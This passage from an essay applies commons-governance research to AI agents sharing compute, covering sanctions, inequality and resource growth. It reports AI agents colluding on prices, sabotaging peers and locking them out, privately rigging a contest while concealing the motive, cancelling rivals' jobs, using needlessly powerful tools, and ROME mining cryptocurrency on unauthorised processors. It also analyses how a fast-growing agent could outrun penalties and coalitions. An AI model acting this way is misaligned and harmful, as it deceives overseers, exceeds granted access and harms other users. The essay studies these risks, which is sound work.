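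The same habit can leave a resource unused. In one experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine jobs were waiting, and one option could complete six jobs while the other could complete two. After the agents saw a record of an earlier success, they all chose the larger option in all 24 trials, so they completed six jobs when eight were possible. The experimenters also tried giving each agent a private random number and a rule to choose the smaller option if the number was below 0.22 and the larger option otherwise. If all nine agents followed this rule, they would complete about 7.4 jobs on average without exchanging messages.

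Fines would do little about either failure, because the agents on the crowded road were already worse off for crowding it. They needed a way to make different choices from one another, such as drawing lots, as the fishers at Alanya did.

Copies may also cooperate against the rules. Anthropic found that agents built on the same model could keep prices high by reading one another's public signals, without communicating directly. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether five models act with consideration for other models. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed more consideration toward their own model family. This preference might help members of a family share a resource, but it might also make a monitor more lenient toward an offender from its own family. Bad conduct can also spread among peers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's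 *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that an agent in a real cyberattack cited what its peers were doing as a reason to continue.

Graduated sanctions work poorly when many copies of an agent each commit a small offence. If a thousand copies each take a little too much for the first time, a system that keeps a separate record for each agent will issue a thousand warnings, even though the pool has lost as much as if one agent had offended a thousand times. To respond in proportion, the group would have to count the copies' offences together.

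## Unequal power and the limits of graduated sanctions

An agent that has become much richer than its peers is easier to identify than a thousand copies that each take slightly too much, but its peers may be unable to punish it. The villages Ostrom studied offer limited guidance because their members did not differ greatly in wealth. In studies of less equal communities, powerful users sometimes paid for rules that everyone needed and sometimes blocked them.

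### Rich users who pay for rules and rich users who block them

Olson was pessimistic about large groups, except those in which one member has a very large stake. In the earlier example, none of the twelve farmers would repair the dam, because the repair cost $10 and each farmer's equal share of the $60 benefit was only $5. If one farmer owned half the land and the benefit were divided in proportion to land owned, that farmer would receive $30 and would make the repair alone. Olson called a group with such a member privileged.

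Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson describe such cases in *Unequal Irrigators*. In Pul Eliya, a village in present-day Sri Lanka, each landowner cleaned the stretch of canal that crossed their own land. The largest landowners had the most to clean but also the most crops to water, so the work could be worth doing even if nobody else did any. Local elites also helped set up irrigation systems in India, China and Japan. Wealth matters at that stage because a canal delivers no water until somebody has paid to build it. Similarly, a company that used 70 per cent of a shared computing cluster might pay for all the monitoring, since it would get 70 per cent of the benefit.

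Powerful users help maintain a shared resource only if they expect to gain from it. In Western Rajasthan, India, large landowners lost interest in looking after the remaining village pastures once they could grow fodder on newly privatised land or buy it.

Such users can block any rule that needs their agreement. Ostrom points out that in some places a small elite can veto a change that would benefit the group overall but leave the elite worse off.

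Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found a reason for such opposition among shrimp fishers in South Texas, who differed in skill. Separate quotas for each fisher, or payments between fishers, were too hard to administer, so a uniform quota was the only option. Under a hypothetical quota of 35 tons, a fisher who usually lands 40 gives up 5, while one who lands 100 gives up 65, so the best fishers have the most reason to resist. Software makes this problem easier to solve because a program can apply a different quota to each agent and pass compensation between them, but the agents still have to agree on the quotas.

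### Unequal irrigators

Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson wanted to know whether the helpful or the harmful effect of inequality is usually stronger. They brought together surveys that each covered dozens of irrigation systems or similar projects.

| Where | Number surveyed | What went with inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen countries | 27 systems with usable income data | Farmers kept the rules and maintained the canals well in 89% of systems with low income inequality, 75% with moderate and 17% with high |
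| Nepal | About 150 systems | Worse water delivery and lower output, but no clear difference in physical condition |
| South India | 48 systems | Poorer canal maintenance; most conflict over water at middling levels of inequality |
| Central Mexico | 54 systems | Poorer maintenance overall, partly because of the rules that unequal groups chose |
| Northern Pakistan | 123 projects, including irrigation and roads | Worst maintenance at middling levels of inequality |

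Inequality mostly did harm or made no difference. The Pakistani projects gave Olson some support, since maintenance improved again where inequality was very high, but the effect he predicted was not the main pattern overall. Most of these results are correlations. The figures for the fifteen countries are especially uncertain, because Tang could not judge income differences in many of his cases. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson also doubt that their conclusion extends to agreements between states, where a very powerful member might help the others to cooperate.

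Inequality affected both which rules the farmers chose and whether they followed them. In Mexico, groups with more unequal landholdings were more likely to share water in proportion to land instead of equally, and systems with proportional shares were less well maintained. In the South Indian villages, the elite broke the water rules more often than other farmers, except where they had written the rules themselves. Compliance was highest where farmers believed everyone had helped make the rules.

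New technology can also shift power from one group of users to another. Farmers near the head of a canal get water before those at the tail. Lam found that Nepali irrigation systems with modern dams performed worse on all his measures, which he attributes to the greater bargaining power these dams give upstream farmers. This is probably because a temporary dam of mud and stones takes many people to rebuild, so upstream farmers have to keep the others content. An agent that no longer needed its peers' work or data would be in a similar position to upstream farmers with a modern dam.

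### How much a poor player can threaten a rich one

*Social dilemmas among unequals*, by Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, uses a mathematical model to show how inequality can remove a group's power over its richest member. In each round of the game, player i receives an endowment eᵢ and decides how much of it to put into a shared fund. The game multiplies each contribution by the player's productivity rᵢ and divides the total equally among all n players. Contributing resembles restraint in a commons because the player gives something up to benefit the group. The players cannot fine one another, but they can stop contributing.

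After each round there is another with probability δ. The players can sustain full contributions only if, for every player i with an endowment,

(δ/n) × (the sum of rⱼeⱼ over all the other players) ≥ (1 − rᵢ/n)eᵢ.

The left side is what player i would lose if the others stopped contributing, and the right side is what player i saves by keeping the endowment.

Suppose two players both have a productivity of 1.6 and the game is certain to continue. If each has 50 units, a player who contributes nothing saves 10 per round and loses 40 once the other retaliates. If one has 90 and the other 10, the rich player saves 18 and loses only 8, so the poor player's threat to retaliate is too weak to deter the rich player from doing this. Cooperation is possible only while the richer player has no more than 80 of the 100 units.

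Some inequality can still help if the players also differ in productivity. Hauser and colleagues recruited 436 people online, who played in pairs for at least 20 rounds under one of five arrangements. The pairs produced the most when the more productive player had the larger endowment. Contributions were substantially lower when the less productive player had it.

Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, confirmed the finding in a larger set of experiments with more than 1,600 participants. In pairs whose more productive member was richer, players contributed about 70 per cent of their endowments, and both gave everything in 43.5 per cent of rounds. In pairs whose less productive member was richer, players contributed about 55 per cent, and both gave everything in 18.3 per cent of rounds. This suggests that a group may benefit from giving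 its more capable agents more compute, provided that the others keep enough for their cooperation to be worth having.

The benefit disappeared when the fund paid out only if contributions reached a fixed threshold. Pairs with unequal endowments reached the threshold less often than equal pairs, whichever player was more productive. *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations* reports a similar experiment in which it made little difference whether one player had twice or three times as much as the other. The likely explanation in both studies is that some people thought everyone should give the same amount, while others thought everyone should give the same share of what they had. Unequal agents would face the same disagreement over a commons that collapses below a certain stock.

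Players in these experiments could not fine one another. Hauser and colleagues warn that sanctions bring further difficulties, because unequal members may disagree about which norm to enforce and richer members may be able to corrupt the enforcers.

### When a rising penalty catches up

An offender who considers only the current round stops once the expected penalty reaches the gain. Suppose monitors detect half of all violations, so the expected penalty is half the full penalty. The full penalty starts at 1 and doubles each round up to 20, the most the group can impose. The table compares an agent that gains 2 from every violation with one whose gain starts at 2 and grows by 50% each round.

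| Round | Penalty | Expected penalty | Steady gain | Growing gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 10.1 |
| 6 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 15.2 |
| 7 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 22.8 |

The agent with the steady gain commits two violations and is deterred from a third, when the expected penalty reaches 2. The other agent never stops. A penalty of 6 in the first round would have deterred it, because the expected penalty of 3 would have exceeded the gain of 2. Its gain would then never have started to grow.

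The second agent continues partly because of the ceiling on penalties. If penalties could keep doubling, the sixth would be 32, with an expected penalty of 16, and even the second agent would stop. But if its gain also doubled each round, the expected penalty would never reach the gain, with or without a ceiling.

The example favors the group in two ways. First, the penalty rises every round, whereas a real group could raise it only after violations it had detected. The agent with the steady gain would then commit four violations, on average, before it faced the penalty of 4. Second, the agents in the example are assumed not to plan. Over six rounds, the growing gains add up to about 41.6 and the expected penalties to 25.5. An agent that foresaw this would go ahead even if the first penalty were 6. Deterring it would take a first penalty of about 33, well above the ceiling.

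Starting with light penalties makes sense if early offences do little lasting harm and the group stays stronger than the offender. Both conditions usually held in villages. Stealing some firewood did not make a villager much better at stealing more, and the others could banish even a persistent thief. An AI agent, however, might use the compute it has taken to earn money and buy more. As the agent grows stronger, the group's harshest penalty may also become less effective, because the agent can resist it or do without the group.

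Heavier first penalties would hurt members who break a rule by mistake. Suppose 100 agents each commit a first violation, 99 of them accidentally, and monitors catch half of the violations. Raising the first penalty from 1 to 6 would cost those 99 agents about 248 in additional fines. That may be acceptable if the hundredth agent could otherwise take over the resource, but not if that agent would only slow everyone's work for an afternoon.

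In economic models of crime, the best penalties can depend on whether people make such mistakes. Emons (2004), in *Subgame-Perfect Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, considers people who may commit an act twice and cannot pay more than they own. The best scheme takes all their wealth for the first offence and nothing for the second. Emons (2007), in *Escalating penalties for repeat offenders*, allows for law-abiding people who offend by accident. Falling penalties are still best if the benefit of the offence is small, but rising penalties are best if it is large. Rising penalties work by making honesty more attractive, presumably because an honest person who slips once loses little. This is an argument for graduated sanctions even against tempting offences, but people in the model can offend only twice, so it does not cover an offender who builds up a long series of growing gains.

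A group could instead tie the penalty to the gain. If monitors detect half of all violations, a fine of twice the gain removes the expected profit in every round, however quickly the gain grows. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' simulated market, fines were a percentage of profit but went no higher than 100 per cent, which would be too low at this rate of detection. Suspension can also work, because a suspended agent cannot use its access to grow. Either remedy requires the group to measure the offender's gain and to be strong enough to impose the penalty.

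### Three agents with conflicting orders

The balance of power among AI agents can change within hours. In August 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model shared a machine, and each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The experimenters watched for four hours how the agents reacted to one another, and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

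Every model soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents used increasingly aggressive methods to sabotage one another's work and protect their own. Some runs ended when one agent forcibly shut the others out. Others ended when all but one agent gave up, or when all three agreed to a truce. Some never reached a settlement.

Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its runs, while most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. Successful agents realised that their rivals had conflicting orders and were not simply hostile. They often apologised, removed the harmful programs they had left and asked for a person to intervene.

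Some of the truces depended on the winner's restraint, which makes their high rate less reassuring. In some runs, Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview locked the other agents out and only later restored their access and made peace. The excluded agents could not have forced them to do this. Anthropic concludes that a more capable model is not necessarily better at coordinating, and may use force sooner.

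Agents also tried to win by choosing the rules. In several runs with Mythos 5, they agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version of the program performed best. One agent, whose assigned language was Rust, proposed an objective, measurable test. In its private reasoning, it noted that Rust would probably win and that it should avoid looking as if it had picked the test for that reason. The other two agents lost, accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

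The contest was open and applied the same test to everyone, but its designer had good reason to expect to win. The Indian elites who kept the rules they had written may have had a similar advantage. If a group adopted such a rule for dividing compute, monitors and graduated sanctions would enforce the advantage, and the agent that benefited would have no violations on record.

The experiment did not involve a commons. The program had to end up in one language, so the agents could not solve their conflict by each taking less, and they had no agreed rules or monitors. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well graduated sanctions would have worked. It does show that when agents built on the same model start on similar terms, one of them can gain control of the machine they all need within hours.

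### Coalitions of weaker agents

Supporters of the commons template can reply that an offender usually faces more than one opponent. Suppose eight agents have 10 units of compute each, and one begins to grow by half each round while the other seven stay the same size. After four rounds it has about 51 units, still less than the others' combined 70, but after five it has about 76. If only three of the others are willing to act, it overtakes their combined 30 after three rounds. A coalition therefore has to act early, when graduated sanctions are lightest.

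Agents can act together when it benefits them. When Anthropic gave its colluding sellers a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Each seller in such a scheme expects a higher profit immediately. Joining a coalition against a powerful offender is less attractive because each member risks retaliation while the others share the benefit.

The members also have to agree on who broke the rules. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. If only one agent has seen a powerful peer break the rules, that agent might likewise keep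 quiet or fail to persuade the others.

A rich offender can also buy off part of a coalition. Suppose its overuse earns it 60 and costs each of seven neighbours 10, and at least five of them must act together to stop it. It can pay three of them 11 each to stay out, which leaves only four, and still keep 27. The four could win one of the three back by together offering just over 10, because the offender can pay each of the three at most 20 and stopping the overuse would save that neighbour 10. But the four would have to negotiate quickly and trust one another to pay.

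Potential allies may prefer to join the strong. People often choose partners for their wealth and productivity as well as their cooperativeness. *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* reports that letting people choose their partners freely can widen differences in wealth. If the most capable agents work mainly with one another, any coalition that could restrain one of them may contain only weak agents.

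### Suppliers, courts and states

The owner of a computing cluster can sanction an agent that is more powerful overall, as long as it can cut off the agent's access, so it is usually a better enforcer than the agent's peers. But the owner may be unwilling to act if the agent's operator is its best customer. Suppose the operator pays 100 a month, and seven smaller customers who complain about the agent pay 5 each. The owner would lose 100 a month by expelling the agent and at most 35 by ignoring the complaints. The owner also has little power over an agent that has moved its work elsewhere, and none over an operator that owns its own chips.

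Courts and governments can raise the maximum penalty. In the earlier illustration, if a court could impose a penalty of 200, with the same 50 per cent chance of detection, the expected penalty would be 100. That would deter the agent with the growing gain as late as round 10, when it stands to gain 77, but not in round 11, when it stands to gain 115. The court has most of a year to act if a round lasts a month, but will probably be too late if a round lasts a day. Temporary orders can help, since freezing an account while the court hears the case also stops the gain from growing.

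Governments can also back a local group's sanctions, as Ostrom notes, but a powerful user can appeal to the same authorities. Opponents of a local rule often seek higher officials who will overturn it, especially where the group has little legal right to govern itself.

Outside enforcement also affects which rules a group adopts. Users who police a rule themselves have a reason to make it acceptable to the others. If the government polices it, Ostrom expects that the rule will more often favour those who made it and burden everyone else. A large AI company might, for example, support quotas based on past use, which would protect its share and keep new competitors small.

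States can also act against the people behind an agent, by fining its operator or seizing its machines. This does not require overpowering the agent itself, but it works only if the state can reach the operator and the operator can still control the agent. A government that expects an economic or military advantage from the agent's growth may choose not to intervene.

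## Returns that keep rising with more resources

An agent that stopped acquiring resources once it had enough would not need fines or courts to restrain it. Users of many traditional commons stopped at that point because a household could use only so much. A family that keeps cows for its own milk and cheese has little use for fifty of them. Suppose a pasture can feed 200 cows and 40 households each want four. Together they graze 160, and the grass recovers without any rules. In general, if n users each want at most q, and nq is below the sustainable yield, there is no commons dilemma.

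### A rule about winter hay

Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people, wrote a limit of this kind into its regulations. Ostrom reports that from 1517 no villager could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. Families grew winter hay on their own plots, so the size of their private meadows limited how many cows they could send to the shared pasture.

The village enforced its quota instead of relying on its members to want little. An official fined anyone who exceeded it, keeping half of the money. Checking was easy, because herdsmen looked after all the cows together and counted them on arrival to work out each family's share of the cheese. Other Swiss villages based quotas on the hay a farmer produced, the value of the farmer's land or shares in a cooperative. Researchers seldom found overused alpine meadows. Where they did, the rules had set the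 limits too high, or several villages had shared a meadow without common rules.

A limit on each household's use protects a pasture only if the number of households stays low enough. Sixty households with four cows each would put 240 cows on the pasture that feeds 200. In Törbel, outsiders who bought land gained no right to the commons, and late marriage, celibacy and emigration kept the population down. In the Japanese villages, a household could not split without the village's permission. For plentiful plants, these villages set only an opening date, so that the plants could mature, and let people gather as much as they liked. AI agents that copy themselves would remove the protection that comes from a limited number of users, even if each copy wanted very little.

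Two of the simulations described earlier suggest that a firm limit on use helps preserve a shared resource. Rehm's agents could catch more fish than they needed and save the surplus, and without laws they often failed even when fish were plentiful. The households in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment could not request more energy than they needed, and they preserved the reserve when it renewed fast enough. The simulations also differ in other ways, so the limit may not explain the different results.

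### Selling the surplus

A market removes the limit on what a household can use. If a family can sell cheese in town, the fifth cow, or even the fiftieth, may be worth as much as the fourth. If the family can also buy hay, even a rule like Törbel's may no longer limit its herd.

The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Market integration, technological change, transformation of value and belief systems* cites the view that a small population and the absence of commercial logging long protected most of Nepal's hill forests. It also reports that people in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, often degrade forests by cutting live wood to sell as fuel in cities. Agrawal expects new harvesting technology to do similar damage if it arrives before users can adapt their rules.

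*Comanagement of coral reef social-ecological systems* (Cinner, McClanahan and colleagues, 2012) examines the effect of markets using 42 reef fisheries in Kenya, Tanzania, Madagascar, Indonesia and Papua New Guinea, all of which local users helped manage. The researchers counted fish underwater and interviewed more than 1,000 people. Reefs that local users helped manage had about 350 kilograms of fish per hectare, compared with 177 on reefs without local management and 619 where nobody could fish.

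Among the managed reefs, overfishing was most strongly linked to market access and dependence on the sea. Compliance was better where sanctions were graduated, and 88 per cent of users said that people mostly or fully kept the rules. But the design of the institutions had little effect on the amount of fish. Cinner and colleagues point out that people may organise to exploit a resource as well as to preserve it. Users can keep every rule and still overfish if the rules allow too large a catch. The link with dependence also suggests that users who need a resource may not protect it, since a poor household may have no other income while the stock recovers.

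*Marine reserves lag behind wilderness in the conservation of key functional roles* found a similar association in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific. Fish communities became richer as travel time from the market increased, levelling off at about 20 hours. The total weight of top predators differed by 69 per cent between the nearest and the most remote reefs.

Markets do not always have this effect. *Market knowledge as a driver of sustainable use of common-pool resources* (Gugissa, Ingenbleek and van Trijp, 2021) reports on a grazing game that Ethiopian herders played for money in groups of five. A herder who grazed heavily earned 8 tokens on good pasture and 3 on degraded pasture. A group that always grazed heavily would earn 200 tokens in total over ten rounds, while a careful group could earn up to 382. Herders who understood livestock markets better grazed more lightly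 while the pasture was good, though the effect weakened when grass was scarce. They may have expected buyers to pay less for thin animals, which would give a seller a reason to protect the pasture. An agent that sells computing work has no such reason to limit its use of a cluster, because heavy use today does not lower the quality of processing time later.

### When the owner prefers to use everything up

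A single user can overuse a resource. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark argued in *Science* that the sole owner of a fishery "might actually prefer extermination to conservation", because a fish stock is an investment and other investments may grow faster.

Suppose the owner of a fish stock could catch and sell all of it for 100, or take only each year's surplus growth and earn 5 a year forever. If investments elsewhere return 10 per cent, the owner does better to sell everything and invest the 100, which earns 10 a year. Conserving the stock is more profitable only if investments elsewhere return less than 5 per cent.

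The owner might also sell part of the stock, because a smaller stock can grow at a faster rate. Suppose a stock of x tonnes grows by

0.2x(1 − x/100)

tonnes a year, the price of fish is constant, and catching them costs nothing. The largest sustainable catch is 5 tonnes a year, from a stock of 50. The owner keeps reducing the stock until one more tonne in the water would add as much to each year's catch as the money from selling it would earn elsewhere. This happens when 0.2(1 − 2x/100) equals the outside return.

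| Return elsewhere | Stock the owner keeps, tonnes | Sustainable catch, tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 5 |
| 5% | 37.5 | 4.7 |
| 10% | 25 | 3.75 |
| 20% or more | 0 | 0 |

If other investments return 10 per cent a year, the owner gains by selling 25 of the original 50 tonnes, because the proceeds earn the value of 2.5 tonnes a year and the annual catch falls by only 1.25 tonnes. The owner keeps the other 25 tonnes, because selling them would earn the value of another 2.5 tonnes a year but eliminate the remaining annual catch of 3.75 tonnes. If other investments return 20 per cent, the owner sells those 25 tonnes too, because the proceeds would earn the value of 5 tonnes a year.

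The main objection to Clark's result is that the last fish are expensive to catch. The University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007) describes a study of two tuna stocks, a prawn and the orange roughy, in which fishing became unprofitable long before the stock ran out. When the stock was plentiful, boats needed 20 to 30 per cent less effort for much the same catch, so the most profitable policy was to leave more fish in the sea. Rising costs give only weak protection to fish that swim in dense schools, because boats can net them cheaply until few are left. According to Cropper's *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (1988), if an owner's benefits are not simply proportional to the catch, using up the whole stock is the best policy only if the stock is small to begin with, even when the outside return exceeds the fastest rate at which the species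 can grow.

The last dollar in a shared account is as easy to withdraw as the first, so increasing difficulty does not protect the account. If ten agents share a treasury of $1 million that earns 5 per cent a year, and each can earn 10 per cent elsewhere, all ten will vote to divide the money, because each agent's $100,000 would then earn $10,000 a year instead of $5,000. Monitoring and graduated sanctions would not preserve the treasury, because no agent would be breaking a rule that the others wanted to keep.

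If the money belongs only to the agents, dividing it harms nobody. But if the treasury also pays for a public database, the people who use the database lose it, and they have no vote. Clark's result is therefore most worrying for resources that outsiders depend on.

### Compute that buys more compute

An agent's best alternative investment may be its own growth. Suppose an agent uses its compute to do paid work and earns enough each month to buy 5 per cent more. If it starts with 100 units, it has about 180 after a year and 323 after two. Each unit it takes from a shared pool today therefore grows to about 1.8 units in a year.

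Growth like this weakens one of the main reasons for restraint. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' calculations, self-interested users who cared enough about later rounds preserved the energy reserve, but they had nowhere to invest the energy they took. An agent that can make compute grow faster outside the pool than inside it will take its share early, however patient it is, because that leaves it with more later. Its peers will also find it harder to deter if they delay, because its gains may outgrow their penalties.

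The growth rate will eventually fall. The agent has to keep finding paying customers, and its owner has to let it reinvest the money. As it grows, chips may become more expensive and the price of its services may drop. An agent could still become much larger than its peers before these limits stop its growth.

### A larger total and a larger share

Whether one agent's growth harms the others depends partly on what they want compute for. Suppose eight agents have 10 units each, and the total then doubles. If they split the new units equally, each has 20 and still holds an eighth of the total. If one agent takes all the new units, it has 90, or 56 per cent of the total, and the others still have 10 each. Those seven can run the same jobs as before, but if the agents are competing for a contract and each agent's chance of winning equals its share of the compute, each of their chances falls from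 12.5 to 6.25 per cent.

The shift can also happen gradually while everyone gains. If one of the eight grows by 50 per cent a year and the others by 20 per cent, after nine years each of the others has about five times as much compute as it started with, but the fast-growing agent has more than the other seven combined. Growth in the total supply therefore eases conflict among agents that each have a fixed amount of work to do, but does not help agents that need to stay ahead of one another.

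In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) tested how much this affects agents' behaviour. Two copies of a model each prepared a software release, using the same limited set of machines. Each could cancel the other's jobs, although its instructions assigned it only its own jobs. Some agents were rewarded for their own result, and others for the gap between their result and their rival's. Kanchi also varied whether a list of possible actions included cancelling the rival's job, and whether the agent was told how cancelling it would affect its own score.

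The table gives the number of runs, out of 52, in which an agent interfered with its rival when the list included that option.

| Model | Own result, effect not stated | Own result, effect stated | Gap with rival, effect not stated | Gap with rival, effect stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 3 | 20 | 52 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 48 |

Agents rarely interfered with their rivals when only their own result counted. When the gap between their results counted and they knew what they would gain by interfering, two of the three models interfered in nearly every run. The agent that started behind never finished its own release, so it could only worsen its rival's result. No agent interfered when interference was left off the list of options, even though it was still possible.

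Newer models behaved much better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did not interfere in any of 100 runs, although they would have benefited from interfering. An operator can also avoid rewarding its agents for how they rank against other agents. It has less control over this when its agents compete with another company's, because customers choose between them.

### When more stops being useful

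Most work brings diminishing returns. Suppose an agent with x servers produces work worth 100√x dollars a month, and each server costs $10 a month. The agent makes the most profit with 25 servers, because a twenty-sixth would add slightly less than $10. It has reason to stop there even if no one else restrains it. But this limit depends on the price of servers, and at $5 each the most profitable number would be 100.

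An agent can also avoid diminishing returns by taking on more customers. If four customers each want the same kind of work, the agent can profitably run 25 servers for each of them, even at the higher price. New customers give the agent a use for whatever resources it can get, as the town market did for the villagers.

Other agents have satiable goals, which they can fully achieve with limited resources. An agent that has to deliver one report needs no compute afterwards, and the agent in the Bit Universe needs only enough energy to fill its workshop. Such goals are one reason to doubt the theory that most goals favour acquiring resources. Thorstad argues that nobody has established the strong version of that theory.

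An agent with a satiable goal may still have a reason to make success more certain. Suppose each attempt at a task has an independent 90 per cent chance of success. Two attempts give a 99 per cent chance of at least one success, and three give 99.9 per cent. If success is worth $100 and each attempt costs $1, the second attempt adds $9 of expected value and the third adds 90 cents, so the agent stops at two. If somebody else pays and the agent ignores the cost, it always has a slight reason to make another attempt.

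Even when returns keep rising, the people or organisations that agents work for can limit how much the agents use. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a test of coding agents, each run was limited to 18,000 seconds (five hours) of processor time. Software blocked new programs once an agent reached the limit and stopped any program that ran past it. Two runs went over, by 17 seconds at most, or about 0.1 per cent. The limit did not cover the computing used to run the models themselves, so an agent could save processor time by reasoning instead of running programs.

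A cluster's owner could also adopt a rule like Törbel's, letting each agent reserve only as many machines as it has jobs ready to run. Someone would have to check that the jobs were real, which is harder than counting cows. Such limits depend on what the owner wants. A company that earns a profit on every additional server has good reason to raise its agents' budgets, even if the agents would not seek more.

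### Do agents take more than a task needs?

Recent tests show that many agents take more than they need, usually to finish the task. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three tools that had limited powers and three that had broader ones, such as administrator access, and any of the six could do the job. Six of the models used an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30 per cent of tasks. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in less than 10 per cent. The small model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9 per cent.

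The agents chose powerful tools more often when the experimenters made the limited tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one limited tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. For most models, the rarest kind of excess was extending an action to more users or systems than necessary. The agents were mostly trying to get past an obstacle rather than build up resources for later. Their excess could still harm others, since an agent with administrator access can do more damage by mistake.

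Other agents only waste resources. The benchmark *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) flags coding agents that repeat a failing command, start too many programs or fill a disk with very large files. An agent that does this on a shared cluster slows everyone's work but gains nothing it could use to acquire more resources, so a warning or suspension may be enough. Agents can also take too little, as idle agents did in Paliskara and colleagues' large teams.

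ROME, an AI agent that a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was developing, is the clearest case of an agent gathering a resource that its task did not call for. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency during its training without being told to. Mining earns digital money for computing work. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that ROME used processors the team had set aside for its training, and that the team learned of it when Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected a burst of security violations.

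Money is useful for almost any goal, so the theory of convergent goals would predict ROME's behaviour. But this single incident does not show that ROME had a plan for the money. Training may have rewarded some related behaviour by accident, as with the agent that collected keys and ignored the chests. Tests that ask a model what it would do cannot establish its goals either. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which uses such a test, cautions that a model may express reasoning about hacking or copying itself without having a corresponding goal.
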